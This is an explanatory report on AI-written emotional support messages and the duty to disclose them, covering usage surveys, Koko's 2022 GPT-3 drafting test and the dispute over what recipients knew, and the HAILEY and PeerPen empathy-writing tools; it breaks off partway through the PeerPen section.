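# AI-written emotional support messages between people and the duty to disclose

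## AI-written support messages and the forms disclosure can take

AI ghostwriting is the use of a language model to write or substantially rewrite a message that a person then sends as their own. People do this with work emails, dating profiles, and messages meant to comfort someone. Suppose a woman texts a friend that her father has died. The friend wants to answer, but every sentence he thinks of sounds hollow. He pastes her text into ChatGPT and asks for something warm and not too long. It returns four sentences, including one about how kind her father always was. He changes a word and sends the message. He is the sender because the message goes out in his name, and the woman, the recipient, believes he wrote it.

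Researchers call the wider field AI-mediated communication. The usual definition is communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on someone's behalf (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020, quoted in Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025, *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*). This covers both one-tap replies in an email program and drafts from ChatGPT. AI ghostwriting is the part of the field where the model supplies most of the words. Knowingly confiding in a chatbot falls outside both terms, because no second person is there to be misled.

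The friend may have a duty to tell her that a model wrote the message, and a company that runs a service where strangers comfort one another may have the same duty to its users. Whether they do depends partly on what the model did and partly on what form the disclosure would take.

### Degrees of help

The friend could have used the model for much less. He could have written the reply himself and had the model correct the spelling, or asked it to revise a clumsy draft. He could also have asked it what to say to someone whose father has just died, then written the reply in his own words. *From Content to Strategy* (2026), a study based on 26 interviews, calls this last practice AI-guided communication and distinguishes it from AI-mediated communication because the user still chooses the words.

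*It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025), a study of privacy preferences, asked respondents to imagine an assistant that prepares messages from a person's past communications and sends them automatically. Such an assistant might have sent his condolences while he was asleep.

These degrees are hard to rank, because a revision can keep his thought and replace nearly every word, while a suggestion can supply the thought and leave the wording to him. The sociologist Erving Goffman's essay *Footing* (1979) splits the ordinary idea of a "speaker" into three roles. The animator physically produces the words, the author chooses the sentiments and the wording, and the principal is the person whose position the words express and who is committed to it. One person fills all three roles in most private messages, but when a press secretary reads out a statement that a speechwriter composed for a president, each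 role belongs to a different person.

| What the model does | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling | Sender | Sender | Sender |
| Revises a draft | Sender | Sender for the sentiments, model for much of the wording | Sender |
| Suggests what to say | Sender | Model for some of the sentiments, sender for the wording | Sender |
| Writes the whole message | Sender | Model | Sender, by choosing to send it |
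| Writes and sends automatically | Model | Model | Sender, in name |

The model is never the principal, because nobody can hold it to a claim of being sorry. But the sender also fits that role less well in the lower rows of the table. By sending the four sentences, the friend has committed himself to the claim that her father was always kind, though he may have met the man only twice. If an assistant sent them on its own, the friend may not know that he has offered condolences, and it is hard to see how the position is his.

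In *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, Wang and Luppi (2026) studied 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic relationships. They consider a model an instrument when it fixes spelling or offers synonyms, but a third party to the relationship once it interprets the partner, weighs the situation and proposes what to say and why. By that test, a suggestion can make the model a third party when a heavy copy-edit does not, although the sender who takes the suggestion still writes every word and so is not using a ghostwriter.

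Ordinary users often see no need to disclose AI help when the AI only offered suggestions. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), one participant thought disclosure unnecessary because the AI had served only "as a reference", and another compared its help to "having a friend to bounce ideas off".

Senders are also unsure what to call themselves. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarizes a finding by Draxler and colleagues that writers feel little ownership of AI-generated text but still declare themselves its authors. In Goffman's terms, they claim the author's role because they are the principal. Many of the users Wang and Luppi quote make a more careful claim, that the feeling is theirs and the model only helped with the words. Wang and Luppi call what these users delegate articulation labor, the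 work of turning a feeling into language that another person can receive. They distinguish it from feeling labor, which nobody can do for someone else. The two can't always be separated. One Reddit user could not tell anger from hurt until ChatGPT asked a question back, so the model had some part in the feeling too.

### How often people do it

None of the available figures isolates comforting messages. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 US adult citizens, found that 20% had used AI to write an email to someone, while 52% had not and would not consider it. YouGov also asked people who write with AI how they use it, and their answers follow the degrees of help fairly closely:

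- 45% had reworded particular sentences or phrases.
- 32% had revised whole documents or messages.
- 22% had the AI write the whole text, then edited and sent it.
- 14% had the AI write the whole text and sent it without editing.

About 41% of respondents said they used AI to write, even if rarely, so the last group is roughly 6% of adult citizens. Those answers apply to reports and cover letters as well as messages.

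A different YouGov poll, of 2,442 US adults in February 2026, asked more directly about texting. In the previous month, 13% had used the AI built into a messaging app to rewrite or edit a message, 13% to draft one from scratch and 8% to generate suggested replies. Two-thirds had used no such feature. Among Gen Z, 22% had used one to rewrite or edit a message. The question didn't cover people who, like the friend in the example, copy text from a separate chatbot.

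The highest figure is in Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report* (2026). Its December 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults asked about emails, social media posts and personal messages together, and 45% of "respondents" used AI for writing or editing them. "Respondents" could mean all the adults surveyed or only those who use AI, and the category of messages is broad. TechRadar's *AI is even writing our Christmas cards now* reports that one in eight Britons has used AI to write Christmas cards. In another YouGov survey, 28% of Americans were open to letting an AI handle their calls and messages and reply for them.

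Usage logs avoid the weaknesses of self-report, but their categories are broad. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a sample of conversations from OpenAI's records. Use outside work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total, and writing was among the three most common topics. About 8% of use was generating personal writing or communication, and a further 10.6% was editing or critiquing text that the user supplied. A condolence note could fall into either group. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, presents use by high-level topic, so a note to a grieving friend is counted only as "writing".

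Judging by these numbers, around a fifth of American adults, and perhaps many more, have probably had a model write something addressed to another person. We can only guess how much of that writing was meant as comfort.

The artist Olivia Tai's "AI confession box" collects anonymous disclosures of AI use, including in personal messages. In April 2026 she set up the purple box in Alamo Square, San Francisco, beside a sign saying that everyone has an AI secret, and invited passersby to leave theirs. ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026) reports that Tai has since set up the box over a dozen times, in New York, Denver and around San Francisco. One person confessed to having AI write a breakup text. Another had used it for an 80th-birthday letter to a girlfriend's grandmother, and a third wrote, "I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text." The box had collected about 400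 secrets by September, according to The News International's *Americans are revealing their AI secrets* (2026).

Tai takes the confessions as evidence that people feel at least a little guilty. That may be right, but the sign had already used the word "confession", and people who felt no guilt had less reason to stop. Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB, who runs a sister project with a wooden box and credits Tai with the idea, puts more weight on confusion. "People don't know what the rules are," Newman told the Harvard Gazette's *Do you have a guilty AI secret?* (2026), and that includes the rules on when to disclose.

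### Peer-support platforms

Friends decide privately whether to use AI to write a support message, but the operator of a peer-support platform can make AI drafting a feature. Peer-support platforms are websites and apps, such as TalkLife and 7 Cups, where a support seeker describes a problem and a peer supporter answers. The supporter has no clinical training and is often a volunteer who has lived through something similar. Koko, one such network, gave its volunteers drafts written by the language model GPT-3.

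Volunteers have good reason to want help writing replies. When someone posts that they haven't slept since a breakup and can't see the point of getting up, most people first think of offering advice ("try going for a run") or reassurance ("it gets better"). A person in distress can easily hear either one as a brush-off. A better reply usually shows that the supporter understands the person's particular trouble, which takes practice few volunteers have had. Fear of making things worse can also keep volunteers from replying.

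Text adds to the difficulty. Wang and Luppi point out, about couples, that it has no tone of voice, pacing or eye contact, so the writer has to make up for them with word choice, punctuation and timing. Couples can at least draw on a shared history, whereas a peer supporter may have only one paragraph from a stranger.

Authorship matters especially in this setting because the platform offers a reply from another person, perhaps one who has been through something similar. A support seeker who wanted a model's answer could have gone directly to a chatbot.

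### Three separate duties

Arguments about disclosure often run together three things that a sender might owe.

A duty to disclose AI help with a support message can take three forms. The first is to volunteer the fact: the sender tells the recipient, unprompted, that ChatGPT helped. The second is to answer truthfully when asked. If the recipient writes back "Did you write this yourself?", the sender must not say yes. A person can accept the second duty and reject the first, and the two differ greatly in practice because a recipient who suspects nothing never asks. The third is to obtain informed consent, which means the recipient agrees beforehand, understands what will be done, and can refuse.

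Disclosure and consent can each occur without the other. A label that arrives with a message comes too late for the recipient to refuse, because she has already begun to read. A support seeker may also agree at sign-up that some replies will be AI-written and later be unable to tell which ones are. Consent is far easier for a platform to ask for than for a friend. An app can ask on its registration page, but a man who asks a grieving woman whether she would accept an AI-drafted condolence largely spoils the condolence by asking.

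One thread that Wang and Luppi collected shows how easily people can confuse the duties. A wife had learned that ChatGPT wrote her husband's cards and apologies. The top commenter said that "the lying about it" would be the dealbreaker, but went on to describe a man who had stayed silent and let his wife believe the words were his own. Such silence breaks a duty to volunteer the information, if there is one, but breaks the duty to answer truthfully only if she had asked. Whether it also deceives depends on what a recipient is entitled to assume about a personal message, and people have long sent greeting cards with verses that somebody else wrote.

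To get his four sentences, the friend also gave a company her message about her father's death without her consent. Wang and Luppi cite an interviewee in a study by Fu and colleagues who balked at pasting in a partner's messages because "it's also their texts". Telling her afterwards that a model helped does not undo this. He could have avoided the problem by having the model check only his own draft, or by asking a general question about condolences that didn't mention her.

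### Who can disclose, and how

The sender, the platform's operator and the chatbot's maker can each disclose AI use, and each knows different things. The sender knows how much the model did and whether he means what the message says. The platform's operator knows which replies came from its own drafting feature but may not notice when a volunteer pastes in text from elsewhere. The chatbot's maker knows what the model generated but usually not whether anyone sent it. The maker could have the model add a disclosure to the draft or suggest that the user mention the help, but the user could delete the disclosure or ignore the suggestion.

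A general notice is the easiest form of disclosure. A platform states in its terms or on a welcome screen that supporters may use AI, or a person tells friends once that a model helps with their texts. The notice covers every message but does not identify which ones AI helped write.

A label on each message is more exact. In their experiments, Khadpe and colleagues used a typical one, "parts of this message were written with the help of AI", which doesn't tell the recipient which parts. The Harvard Gazette notes, in connection with journalism, that "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a quick source search to an edit that amounts to a rewrite. On a condolence message, such a label would reveal that the model had some part in composing it, but not how large a part. It also wouldn't tell the recipient whether the sender stands behind the words, which may be what the recipient cares about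 most.

The sender can disclose the help and express care in his own words: "I didn't know how to say this, so I had help writing it, but I've been thinking about you all day." Only the sender can truthfully write this, and no platform can check it. It also makes a message about the recipient's father partly about the sender's trouble with writing.

Sometimes two people use an AI together, so the question of disclosure doesn't arise. Wang and Luppi describe a couple with a recurring argument about chores who together turned on ChatGPT's voice mode and asked it to "translate" each side to the other. Both could hear what the model contributed.

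## Koko: GPT-3 drafts on a peer-support network

In October 2022, the nonprofit Koko tested drafts written by OpenAI's GPT-3 on its peer-support network. The test lasted a few days, and hardly anyone outside Koko seems to have known about it. On 6 January 2023, Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, described it in a Twitter thread that began *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*. One sentence in the thread led many readers to believe that people in distress had mistaken a model's words for a human's and found out afterwards. Morris denied this the next day, and published accounts of the test still conflict.

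### From a request to a reply

Koko uses a chatbot, Koko Bot, to pass anonymous messages between users. Vice tried it on the chat service Discord for *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling and Then Realizes* (2023). The bot asked Vice's reporters what kind of problem they had, with options including dating, family and eating disorders. It then asked them to describe the problem and tag their "most negative thought" about it, and sent the text to another user. While they waited, it asked them to help somebody else, so someone seeking support could become a peer supporter within minutes.

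Supporters already had some help with wording. When Vice's reporters answered a person who had trouble loving themselves, they had to pick from "You're NOT a loser", "I've been there", "Sorry to hear this :(" and "Other", then add a few sentences of their own.

The October test added a much larger kind of help. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the steps partly from Morris's demonstration video:

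1. The supporter received an anonymous post and chose either to write a reply alone or to write one "With Koko".
2. Choosing "With Koko" called up a version of GPT-3 with extra training to respond positively to posts about mental health. It produced a draft in seconds.
3. The supporter sent the draft as it stood, edited it or discarded it.
4. If the supporter sent it, the recipient got the reply with a note that it was "written in collaboration with Kokobot".

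Morris called this a "co-pilot" approach, with humans supervising the AI, but how much they supervised it is unknown. Grohol (2023) points out in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* that Morris did not say how many replies supporters edited significantly. Morris told Vice that after reading enough of the replies, he could start to see which ones supporters had sent largely as GPT-3 wrote them.

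The recipient probably couldn't ask the supporter whether GPT-3 had helped write a reply. Morris, Kouddous and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications*, describe Koko as a service where a post gets replies and neither side can continue the conversation. If that was still true in 2022, a recipient could learn of GPT-3's part only from Koko.

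### The reported results

Morris reported that GPT-3 had helped with about 30,000 messages to about 4,000 people. He said that recipients rated the AI-assisted replies significantly higher than replies that people wrote on their own (p < .001), and that response times fell by 50%, to well under a minute. No published study supports these figures, and Morris told Vice that Koko had no plan to publish one.

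Even the count of messages is uncertain. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that supporters sent 30,000 AI-assisted messages. According to *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, Koko offered GPT-3's help on 30,000 posts and supporters accepted about half the time. The average recipient would have had seven or eight AI-assisted replies on the first version and about four on the second. (Gizmodo's title also names the wrong model. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, after the test was over.)

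The result on ratings is hard to interpret. A p-value below .001 means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, but with thousands of ratings even a very small gap can reach that level, and Morris didn't report its size. He also didn't describe any random assignment. Supporters chose when to use GPT-3, so they may have used it for simpler posts, or those who liked it may already have been better at the job. The direction of the result is still plausible, since a controlled trial on the TalkLife network also found that AI help made supporters' replies more empathetic.

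The drafts saved time because accepting one is faster than typing a reply. But Morris came to see the saved time as part of the problem. He wrote in the thread that a machine isn't "taking time out of their day to think about you," and that a reply that takes three seconds to generate "feels cheap somehow". He compared it to an e-card, which may carry the same words as a paper card but doesn't require anyone to go out and buy it.

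### What recipients knew

The dispute is mostly about one sentence: "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work." The sentence came shortly after the figures on ratings, so most readers took "people" to mean the recipients. They understood it to say that recipients had liked the replies until they learned how supporters had produced them.

Morris gave a different account over the following days. He wrote that Koko had not been "pairing people up to chat with GPT-3, without their knowledge", that the feature was "opt-in", and that everyone knew about it while it was live. He told Vice that recipients knew from the start, because Koko labelled the replies and had introduced users to the concept when they joined. He told Gizmodo that by the "people" who learned, he meant himself and his team.

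That last explanation varies between accounts. According to NowThis' *When AI Meets Mental Health ... Where is the Line?* (2023), Morris had meant the peer supporters. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed*, published some months later, has a third version, in which Koko's leaders found that users could often tell when a reply came from a bot and disliked it once they knew. The word "learned" does not fit the team or the supporters very well, since the team had built the feature and the supporters had chosen to use it.

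The sentence makes more sense in light of what Morris told Vice and Gizmodo about his own experience reading the messages. He found the drafts well written but formulaic, and he came to prefer messages in which he could sense a person. If that is what he meant, the most quoted line of the thread describes the preferences of Koko's staff and isn't evidence that recipients reject AI-written comfort when they find out about it, though people often cite the test for that.

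The evidence for each kind of disclosure varies in strength:

| Who | What Koko disclosed | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | That a bot would draft the reply | Before they chose "With Koko" | Morris's demonstration video |
| Recipients | That the reply was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot" | With each AI-assisted reply | Morris's interviews and Koko's statement |
| New users | Something about the bot's role | At sign-up | Morris's interviews only |
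| The public | That the test had taken place | 6 January 2023 | Morris's thread |

The label very probably existed. Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), a statement Morris signed, says recipients saw it every time a supporter used GPT-3. Vice, Gizmodo and New Scientist quote nobody who received one of the replies, so the claim has no outside confirmation, but nobody has contradicted it either.

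The explanation at sign-up is much weaker evidence of disclosure. Morris told Vice that users correspond with the bot all the time and "were introduced to this concept during onboarding". "This concept" could mean that a bot may help write replies, or only that Koko has a bot. The test ran for just a few days, so anyone who had joined earlier would have missed a sign-up notice about GPT-3 unless Koko showed it to them again. The feature was "opt-in" for supporters, who could ignore it, but not for recipients.

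News outlets handled the correction differently. New Scientist updated *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) to include the label. At Ars Technica, Edwards updated *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* only on a point of law, and the subheading still says that Koko gave 4,000 people help from GPT-3 "without telling them first". InsideHook's *This Mental Health Service Used an AI Chatbot Without Telling Its Customers* gives the first reading in its title. A law firm's note, Advertising Law Updates' *Mental Health Startup Criticized for AI Use*, repeats the claim that the support stopped working once users learned of the AI.

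Two articles contain both accounts. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* states that Koko did not inform recipients, then quotes Morris's denial. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* mentions the label but reports that the test happened without users' "explicit knowledge or consent". The second article's account can be defended, because a recipient may read a label and still not know what the model did.

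### Whether the label could inform a distressed reader

The label "Written in collaboration with Koko Bot" does not mention AI or a language model. Koko users knew Koko Bot as the program that asked the opening questions and delivered the messages. Users who had answered other people's posts had probably also seen its ready-made openings, such as "I've been there". The label would apply equally to a reply made from one of those openings and two sentences a person typed, and to a reply written entirely by GPT-3.

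Koko's introduction on Discord promised "real people who truly get you", which also suggested that people wrote the messages. In October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, few people had seen a program write a fluent paragraph of sympathy, so recipients had less reason than they would today to suspect that a program had drafted a message.

The readers were also young and often upset. New Scientist, citing Koko's website, notes that most people who have used its services are adolescents. Someone who has just written down the worst thing they believe about themselves will look first for the answer and may hardly notice a line about how it was written. Grohol calls the label cryptic and adds that Koko gave no clear way to opt out of the "collaboration".

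Morris said that recipients "could decide to read or not". Perhaps they saw the label before choosing whether to open the reply, which would have been better than a label underneath it. But Morris doesn't mention offering them a reply written without GPT-3, so a recipient who declined might have received no reply.

Morris's figures don't show whether recipients noticed and understood the label. If they did, they rated the replies highly while knowing about the AI, and the test doesn't support the idea that a message stops comforting people once they know where it came from. If they didn't, they were rating what they took to be a person's words, and the label did not work as disclosure. A sentence such as "An AI program drafted this reply and a volunteer chose to send it" would have made recipients much more likely to notice and understand the disclosure, and it is hardly longer than the label.

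### Koko's earlier experiments

Morris already had evidence that the stated source of a reply could change how people received it. Koko came out of his doctoral work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to MIT, an online tool gave better results than expressive writing, an established exercise, in a trial there with 166people who had symptoms of depression. The tool taught users cognitive reappraisal, which means finding another way to see a bad situation. Koko's users later practised this on one another's posts.

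In 2016 Koko tried having its bot comfort people directly. Koko had no model that could write good replies, so Morris and colleagues had the bot reuse old ones. When a new post arrived, the software searched Koko's archive for an earlier post with similar wording and meaning. If it found a close enough match, it took a reply that the earlier user had rated well and presented it to the new user as the bot's own. Users rated 79.2% of the bot's 3,770 replies "ok" or "good", though they rated replies from peers higher. Some of the bot's replies didn't fit the user, such as one that took a boy for a girl. Others repeated a peer's personal disclosure as if it were the bot's, such as having struggled with an eating disorder.

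People might have preferred their peers' replies only because those replies fitted better. So in January 2018 the researchers ran a controlled experiment with 1,284 new users in which peers wrote every reply. Two-thirds saw the usual notice that someone had replied to their post. The rest saw a notice in which the bot presented the reply as its own and described itself as "just a robot" that was still learning. Users rated 60.6% of the replies "good" when they believed a peer had written them and 51.6% when they believed the bot had.

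Those nine points are a label effect, the change in how people receive a message when they are told a machine wrote it instead of a person. The researchers acknowledge that the bot's apologetic tone may explain some of the gap, and they couldn't check whether users believed the notice. The experiment also doesn't predict the effect of the 2022 label, which named a bot as one of two contributors. Researchers have since tested labels on comforting messages more carefully.

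The 2018 paper also contains most of the explanation that Morris gave for the later test. Morris and colleagues wrote that machines' empathy might always seem inauthentic because machines have no lived experience, and that the effort behind a reply may matter as much as its content. They also quoted the sociologist Sherry Turkle's warning about a machine that starts as a solution and ends as "a usurper", which Morris quoted again in the thread. He held these views years before October 2022, which is another reason not to read them as findings from that test.

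### Whether Koko needed consent

The main US regulation on research with human subjects is part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its core is the Common Rule, which 16 federal agencies adopted in 1991. According to UNC's *Final (Revised) Common Rule*, the rule protects people in federally funded research by requiring that participants give informed consent, that an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that weighs the risks to participants, review each study before it begins, and that the institution give assurances that it will comply.

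The consent rule, in the older wording given in Columbia University's *General requirements for informed consent (45 CFR 46.116)*, requires investigators to give people enough opportunity to consider whether to take part, use language they can understand, and minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence. A label on a reply could not meet that standard because it did not ask recipients whether they wanted to take part.

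Koko probably didn't have to meet the federal consent requirement. Edwards first wrote that US law forbids research on people without their consent unless an IRB waives that requirement, then corrected the article because the regulation covers only federal research projects. Gizmodo also corrected a claim that such research is illegal. No report mentions federal money in the Koko test, and a private service that pays for its own work can generally try a new feature on its users without asking an ethics board. Gizmodo concluded that a company offering mental health support outside medicine can do "whatever you want to your customers". That is roughly right about research ethics rules, but consumer-protection and privacy law still apply to the company.

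Morris made the stronger claim that the test would have been exempt even at a university. He said that Koko collected no identifying information, everyone had consented when they began using the service, the test involved no deception or added risk, and Koko did not intend to publish. The last reason has some force because the Common Rule defines research as systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and a company checking whether a feature works may not be doing that. But Morris then presented the test to the public as an experiment, with a p-value and conclusions about machine empathy.

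He did not say which exemption he had in mind. The most likely one covers "benign behavioral interventions". *Exemptions 45 CFR 46 104*, from the US Army's medical research command (USAMRDC), gives very mild examples, such as playing an online game, solving puzzles in a noisy room and dividing a small sum of cash with another person. *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), from the federal advisory committee SACHRP, explains that IRB review would add little in such research because the risk is low and participants agree beforehand.

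Koko's test fits this exemption poorly. The exemption is limited to adults, while most of Koko's users are adolescents. It also requires participants to agree to the intervention itself. The user agreement that Morris and colleagues describe in their 2018 paper covered privacy and the use of people's data in research, and a user could accept it without agreeing to receive comfort from a model. The exemption also does not apply if researchers deceive participants about the study's nature or purpose, unless participants agreed in advance to be misled. Morris's claim therefore depends partly on whether recipients could understand the label.

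Many of the critics objected on ethical rather than legal grounds. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Gizmodo that anyone who goes beyond the standard of care should "overly disclose what you're doing", because people looking for peer support are vulnerable. In *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, the bioethicist Art Caplan said that anyone who wanted to set back AI in mental health should "start exactly this way". He thought it was unclear whether users had known, and called the test highly unethical if they had not.

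Morris's corrections address some of these objections better than others. Luke Stark, who studies information and media at Western University in Ontario, told Vice that deceiving research participants without good reason is unethical. If recipients saw and understood the label, his objection is much weaker. The linguist Emily Bender asked who would be accountable if the AI suggested something harmful, and whether Koko was leaving all that responsibility to the volunteers who chose to use the AI. Even a perfectly clear label would not answer her question. The volunteers were untrained, and some had come to Koko for help themselves.

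In its statement, Koko defends the feature by comparing it to the starter text that social networks offer for wishing a friend a happy birthday. The comparison helps explain why a supporter might welcome a draft, but it is less reassuring about the recipient. Koko itself says that the fourth automatic congratulation on a work anniversary "rings less true" than a message from someone who knows you. A hollow reply to a lonely teenager might also do much more harm than a hollow birthday greeting.

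### Koko since 2023

Koko had withdrawn the feature long before the public criticism. Morris told Gizmodo that the team stopped after a few days because the replies "felt kind of sterile". In response to the criticism, Koko announced that its clinical advisory board would discuss guidelines for future work, "specifically regarding IRB approval". The statement did not commit Koko to seeking approval or changing the label.

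Grohol inferred from the announcement that Koko had not consulted the board before the test. He also recalled that in January 2017 Koko released its bot on two Reddit forums without warning. Users there were angry that a program was analysing their words without their consent.

Koko's recent work relies less on strangers writing to one another. In an interview, *We have to reach young people where they are* (Kantor, 2025), Morris said that all of Koko's services are now self-guided. He described short programs on subjects such as stress, self-harm and body image, many of them designed to take ten minutes or less, and did not mention AI drafts for peer supporters. Koko is also starting partnerships with companies that run language models and companion chatbots, so that their struggling users can find its programs. Stanford Law School's short biography *Robert Morris* calls the programs "AI-based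 digital interventions" and lists OpenAI among the companies Koko has worked with.

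## HAILEY and PeerPen: writing tools for volunteer supporters

Koko gave its volunteers finished drafts and sent the resulting messages to people in distress. Two university groups have built tools that leave more of the writing to the peer supporter, and studied the tools without sending the replies to anyone. HAILEY, from the University of Washington, suggests changes to a reply as the supporter types it. PeerPen, from the University of Illinois, can either write a draft or revise the supporter's own. The two studies are much more informative about the people who write support messages than about those who receive them.

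### How HAILEY edits a reply

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, illustrate HAILEY with a post from someone whose job is becoming more stressful every day. A supporter begins to answer, "Don't worry! I'm there for you." A prompt above the text box offers help, and if the supporter clicks on it, HAILEY suggests two changes:

- Replace "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!"
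- Insert "Have you tried talking to your boss?" at the end.

Each suggestion has its own button, so the supporter can accept one and ignore the other. They can also edit the result or reload to see alternatives. A supporter who accepts both sends "It must be a real struggle! I'm there for you. Have you tried talking to your boss?" Only four of those seventeen words are the supporter's own. When the original reply is short, a tool designed for small edits can end up writing most of the message.

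The suggestions come from a model the group adapted from GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of the model Koko used. The group trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program rewards a model's better outputs. The program rewarded edits that raised a reply's empathy score while keeping the reply fluent, coherent and specific to the post. Tim Althoff, the paper's senior author, told UW News, the university's news service, that the group trained the model to change as little as possible so that it wouldn't detract from the contact between two people.

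Supporters could still get much more than a small change if they clicked the prompt while the text box was empty, because every word HAILEY suggested was then new. Reloading could also bring up a sentence that wasn't true of the supporter. One alternative in the job example is "I know how difficult things can be at work", which a supporter who has never had a job could insert with one click. A participant in the trial complained that the feedback "would consistently assume I've been through the same thing". Koko's early bot made a similar mistake when it repeated a peer's disclosures as its own. Similar experience is much of what a peer supporter has to offer, so inventing it seems worse than borrowing a phrase.

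### The TalkLife trial

Between April and September 2021, more than a year before Koko's test, the researchers recruited 300 supporters through a pop-up on TalkLife. They randomly assigned 139 to write with HAILEY and 161 to write without it. Everyone read a short lesson on empathy and then answered ten existing posts. The posts came from a pool of 1,500 that TalkLife users had written between 2012 and 2020, and the researchers had filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm.

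The trial took place on a separate site that looked like TalkLife's chat feature. Unlike Koko's replies, those written in the trial were not sent to anyone, and the consent form promised that they would not appear on TalkLife or anywhere else online. Some later accounts blur this, including *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025), an essay on AI in crisis support that places the experiment on TalkLife itself and calls Koko's test similar.

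Sharma and colleagues used a classifier, a program trained to recognise empathy in text, to score each reply from 0 to 6. The score was based on emotional reactions, signs of understanding, and questions that explore what the person feels. The researchers then asked 50 other TalkLife users to read 1,390 pairs of replies, one written with HAILEY and one without, and choose the more empathic reply in each pair. People also rated replies that the model wrote alone and replies already on TalkLife.

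| Replies | Expressed empathy (0–6) | Share preferred as more empathic | Share judged to be human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already on TalkLife | 1.11 | 18.42% | Not reported |
| Participants without HAILEY | 1.48 | 37.40% | 69.55% |
| Participants with HAILEY | 1.77 | 46.87% | 65.38% |
| Model alone | 2.10 | 48.20% | 36.49% |

HAILEY raised expressed empathy by 0.29 points, or 19.60%, on the classifier's scale. In the main comparison, raters preferred the assisted reply in 46.87% of pairs and the unassisted one in 37.40%, and rated the rest equal. The raters' preferences are better evidence, because the researchers had trained HAILEY's model to raise the classifier's score. Sharma and colleagues make this point about the replies the model wrote alone, but it also partly applies to replies in which a supporter accepted a suggestion.

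The gap between the replies already on TalkLife and those that participants wrote unaided is 0.37 points, which is larger than HAILEY's effect. The gap could come from the short lesson, the instruction to be empathic, or the kind of person who volunteers for such a study, and the trial can't separate these. If the lesson explains much of the gap, a platform could get much of the benefit without any AI, although Sharma and colleagues note that the effect of training usually fades.

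HAILEY helped most when supporters found the replies hard to write. Among the 91 participants who said that writing them had been hard, those with HAILEY averaged 1.74 and those without it 1.25, a difference of 38.88%. Among the rest, the averages were 1.79 and 1.60. With HAILEY, people who found writing hard did almost as well as everyone else. But the researchers asked about difficulty only at the end, so using HAILEY might have changed the answers. A second comparison avoids this problem because participants reported their experience of peer support before they started. HAILEY's effect was 33.68% among those with no experience and 12.53% among those with some.

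Supporters also tired less with HAILEY. Expressed empathy fell by about 26% from the first five replies to the last five in the group without HAILEY, and by about 5% in the group with it.

About 65% of participants mostly used the suggestions by clicking the buttons, 18% put ideas from them in their own words, and 17% didn't use them. Only 2.59% both consulted HAILEY on every post and always used what it offered. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that supporters didn't rely on it too much. That seems fair, particularly as the instructions had strongly recommended checking the suggestions every time. But each supporter wrote only ten replies, for a study, and volunteers who answer many more posts may be less careful.

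Participants who never consulted HAILEY wrote the least empathic replies, with an average empathy score of 1.13. This doesn't show that consulting it would have helped them, since people who ignored the prompt may also have put less effort into the task.

### What HAILEY's results leave open

On empathy, the trial doesn't support Althoff's statement to UW News that people and AI together did better than either did alone. Raters liked the model's own replies about as much as the assisted ones (p = 0.23), and the classifier scored the model's own replies higher. The assisted replies did better on what the researchers call authenticity. Raters thought a person had written 65.38% of them, compared with 36.49% of the model's.

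That figure comes from asking whether a reply was human-written or computer-generated. It measures whether a reply can pass as a person's, not whether the sender meant it. A reply that passes easily is no advantage to a support seeker who would want to know about AI help, because nothing in it would prompt them to ask. Today's models also write far better than one based on GPT-2, so replies written by a model alone would probably be harder to pick out now.

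The support seekers who had written the posts, some of them nine years earlier, never saw the replies, and nobody told them that an AI had helped. So the trial measured expressed empathy, which raters or software find in a text, rather than what a distressed person feels on reading it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the difference and explain that collecting ratings from support seekers is difficult and carries ethical risks. They also cite psychotherapy research that links expressed empathy to better outcomes. In therapy, though, the client usually has good reason to think the empathy is the therapist's own.

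The trial had no condition in which readers learned that a particular reply was AI-assisted, so it can't show whether the gain would last if the AI's help were disclosed. Koko's 2018 experiment gave some reason to doubt that it would, since users rated peers' replies lower when a bot presented them as its own. Nearly 78% of the supporters who used HAILEY wanted something like it on TalkLife or a similar platform, but they were answering as people who write replies rather than receive them.

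### PeerPen's drafts and revisions

In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) offer both drafting and revising in an imitation of Reddit. The comment box has two extra buttons. "Generate" writes a complete reply to the post, which the supporter can edit. "Improve" proposes separate replacements and insertions for the text already in the box, much as HAILEY did, with the old words struck through in red and the new ones in green. Supporters can combine the two, for example by generating a draft, editing it and then asking for improvements.

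The buttons use versions of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. In earlier work, the researchers had trained these versions on exchanges from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and on members' votes on replies. Participants also answered posts about suicide, which the HAILEY trial had filtered out. As in that trial, the replies were not posted outside the study.

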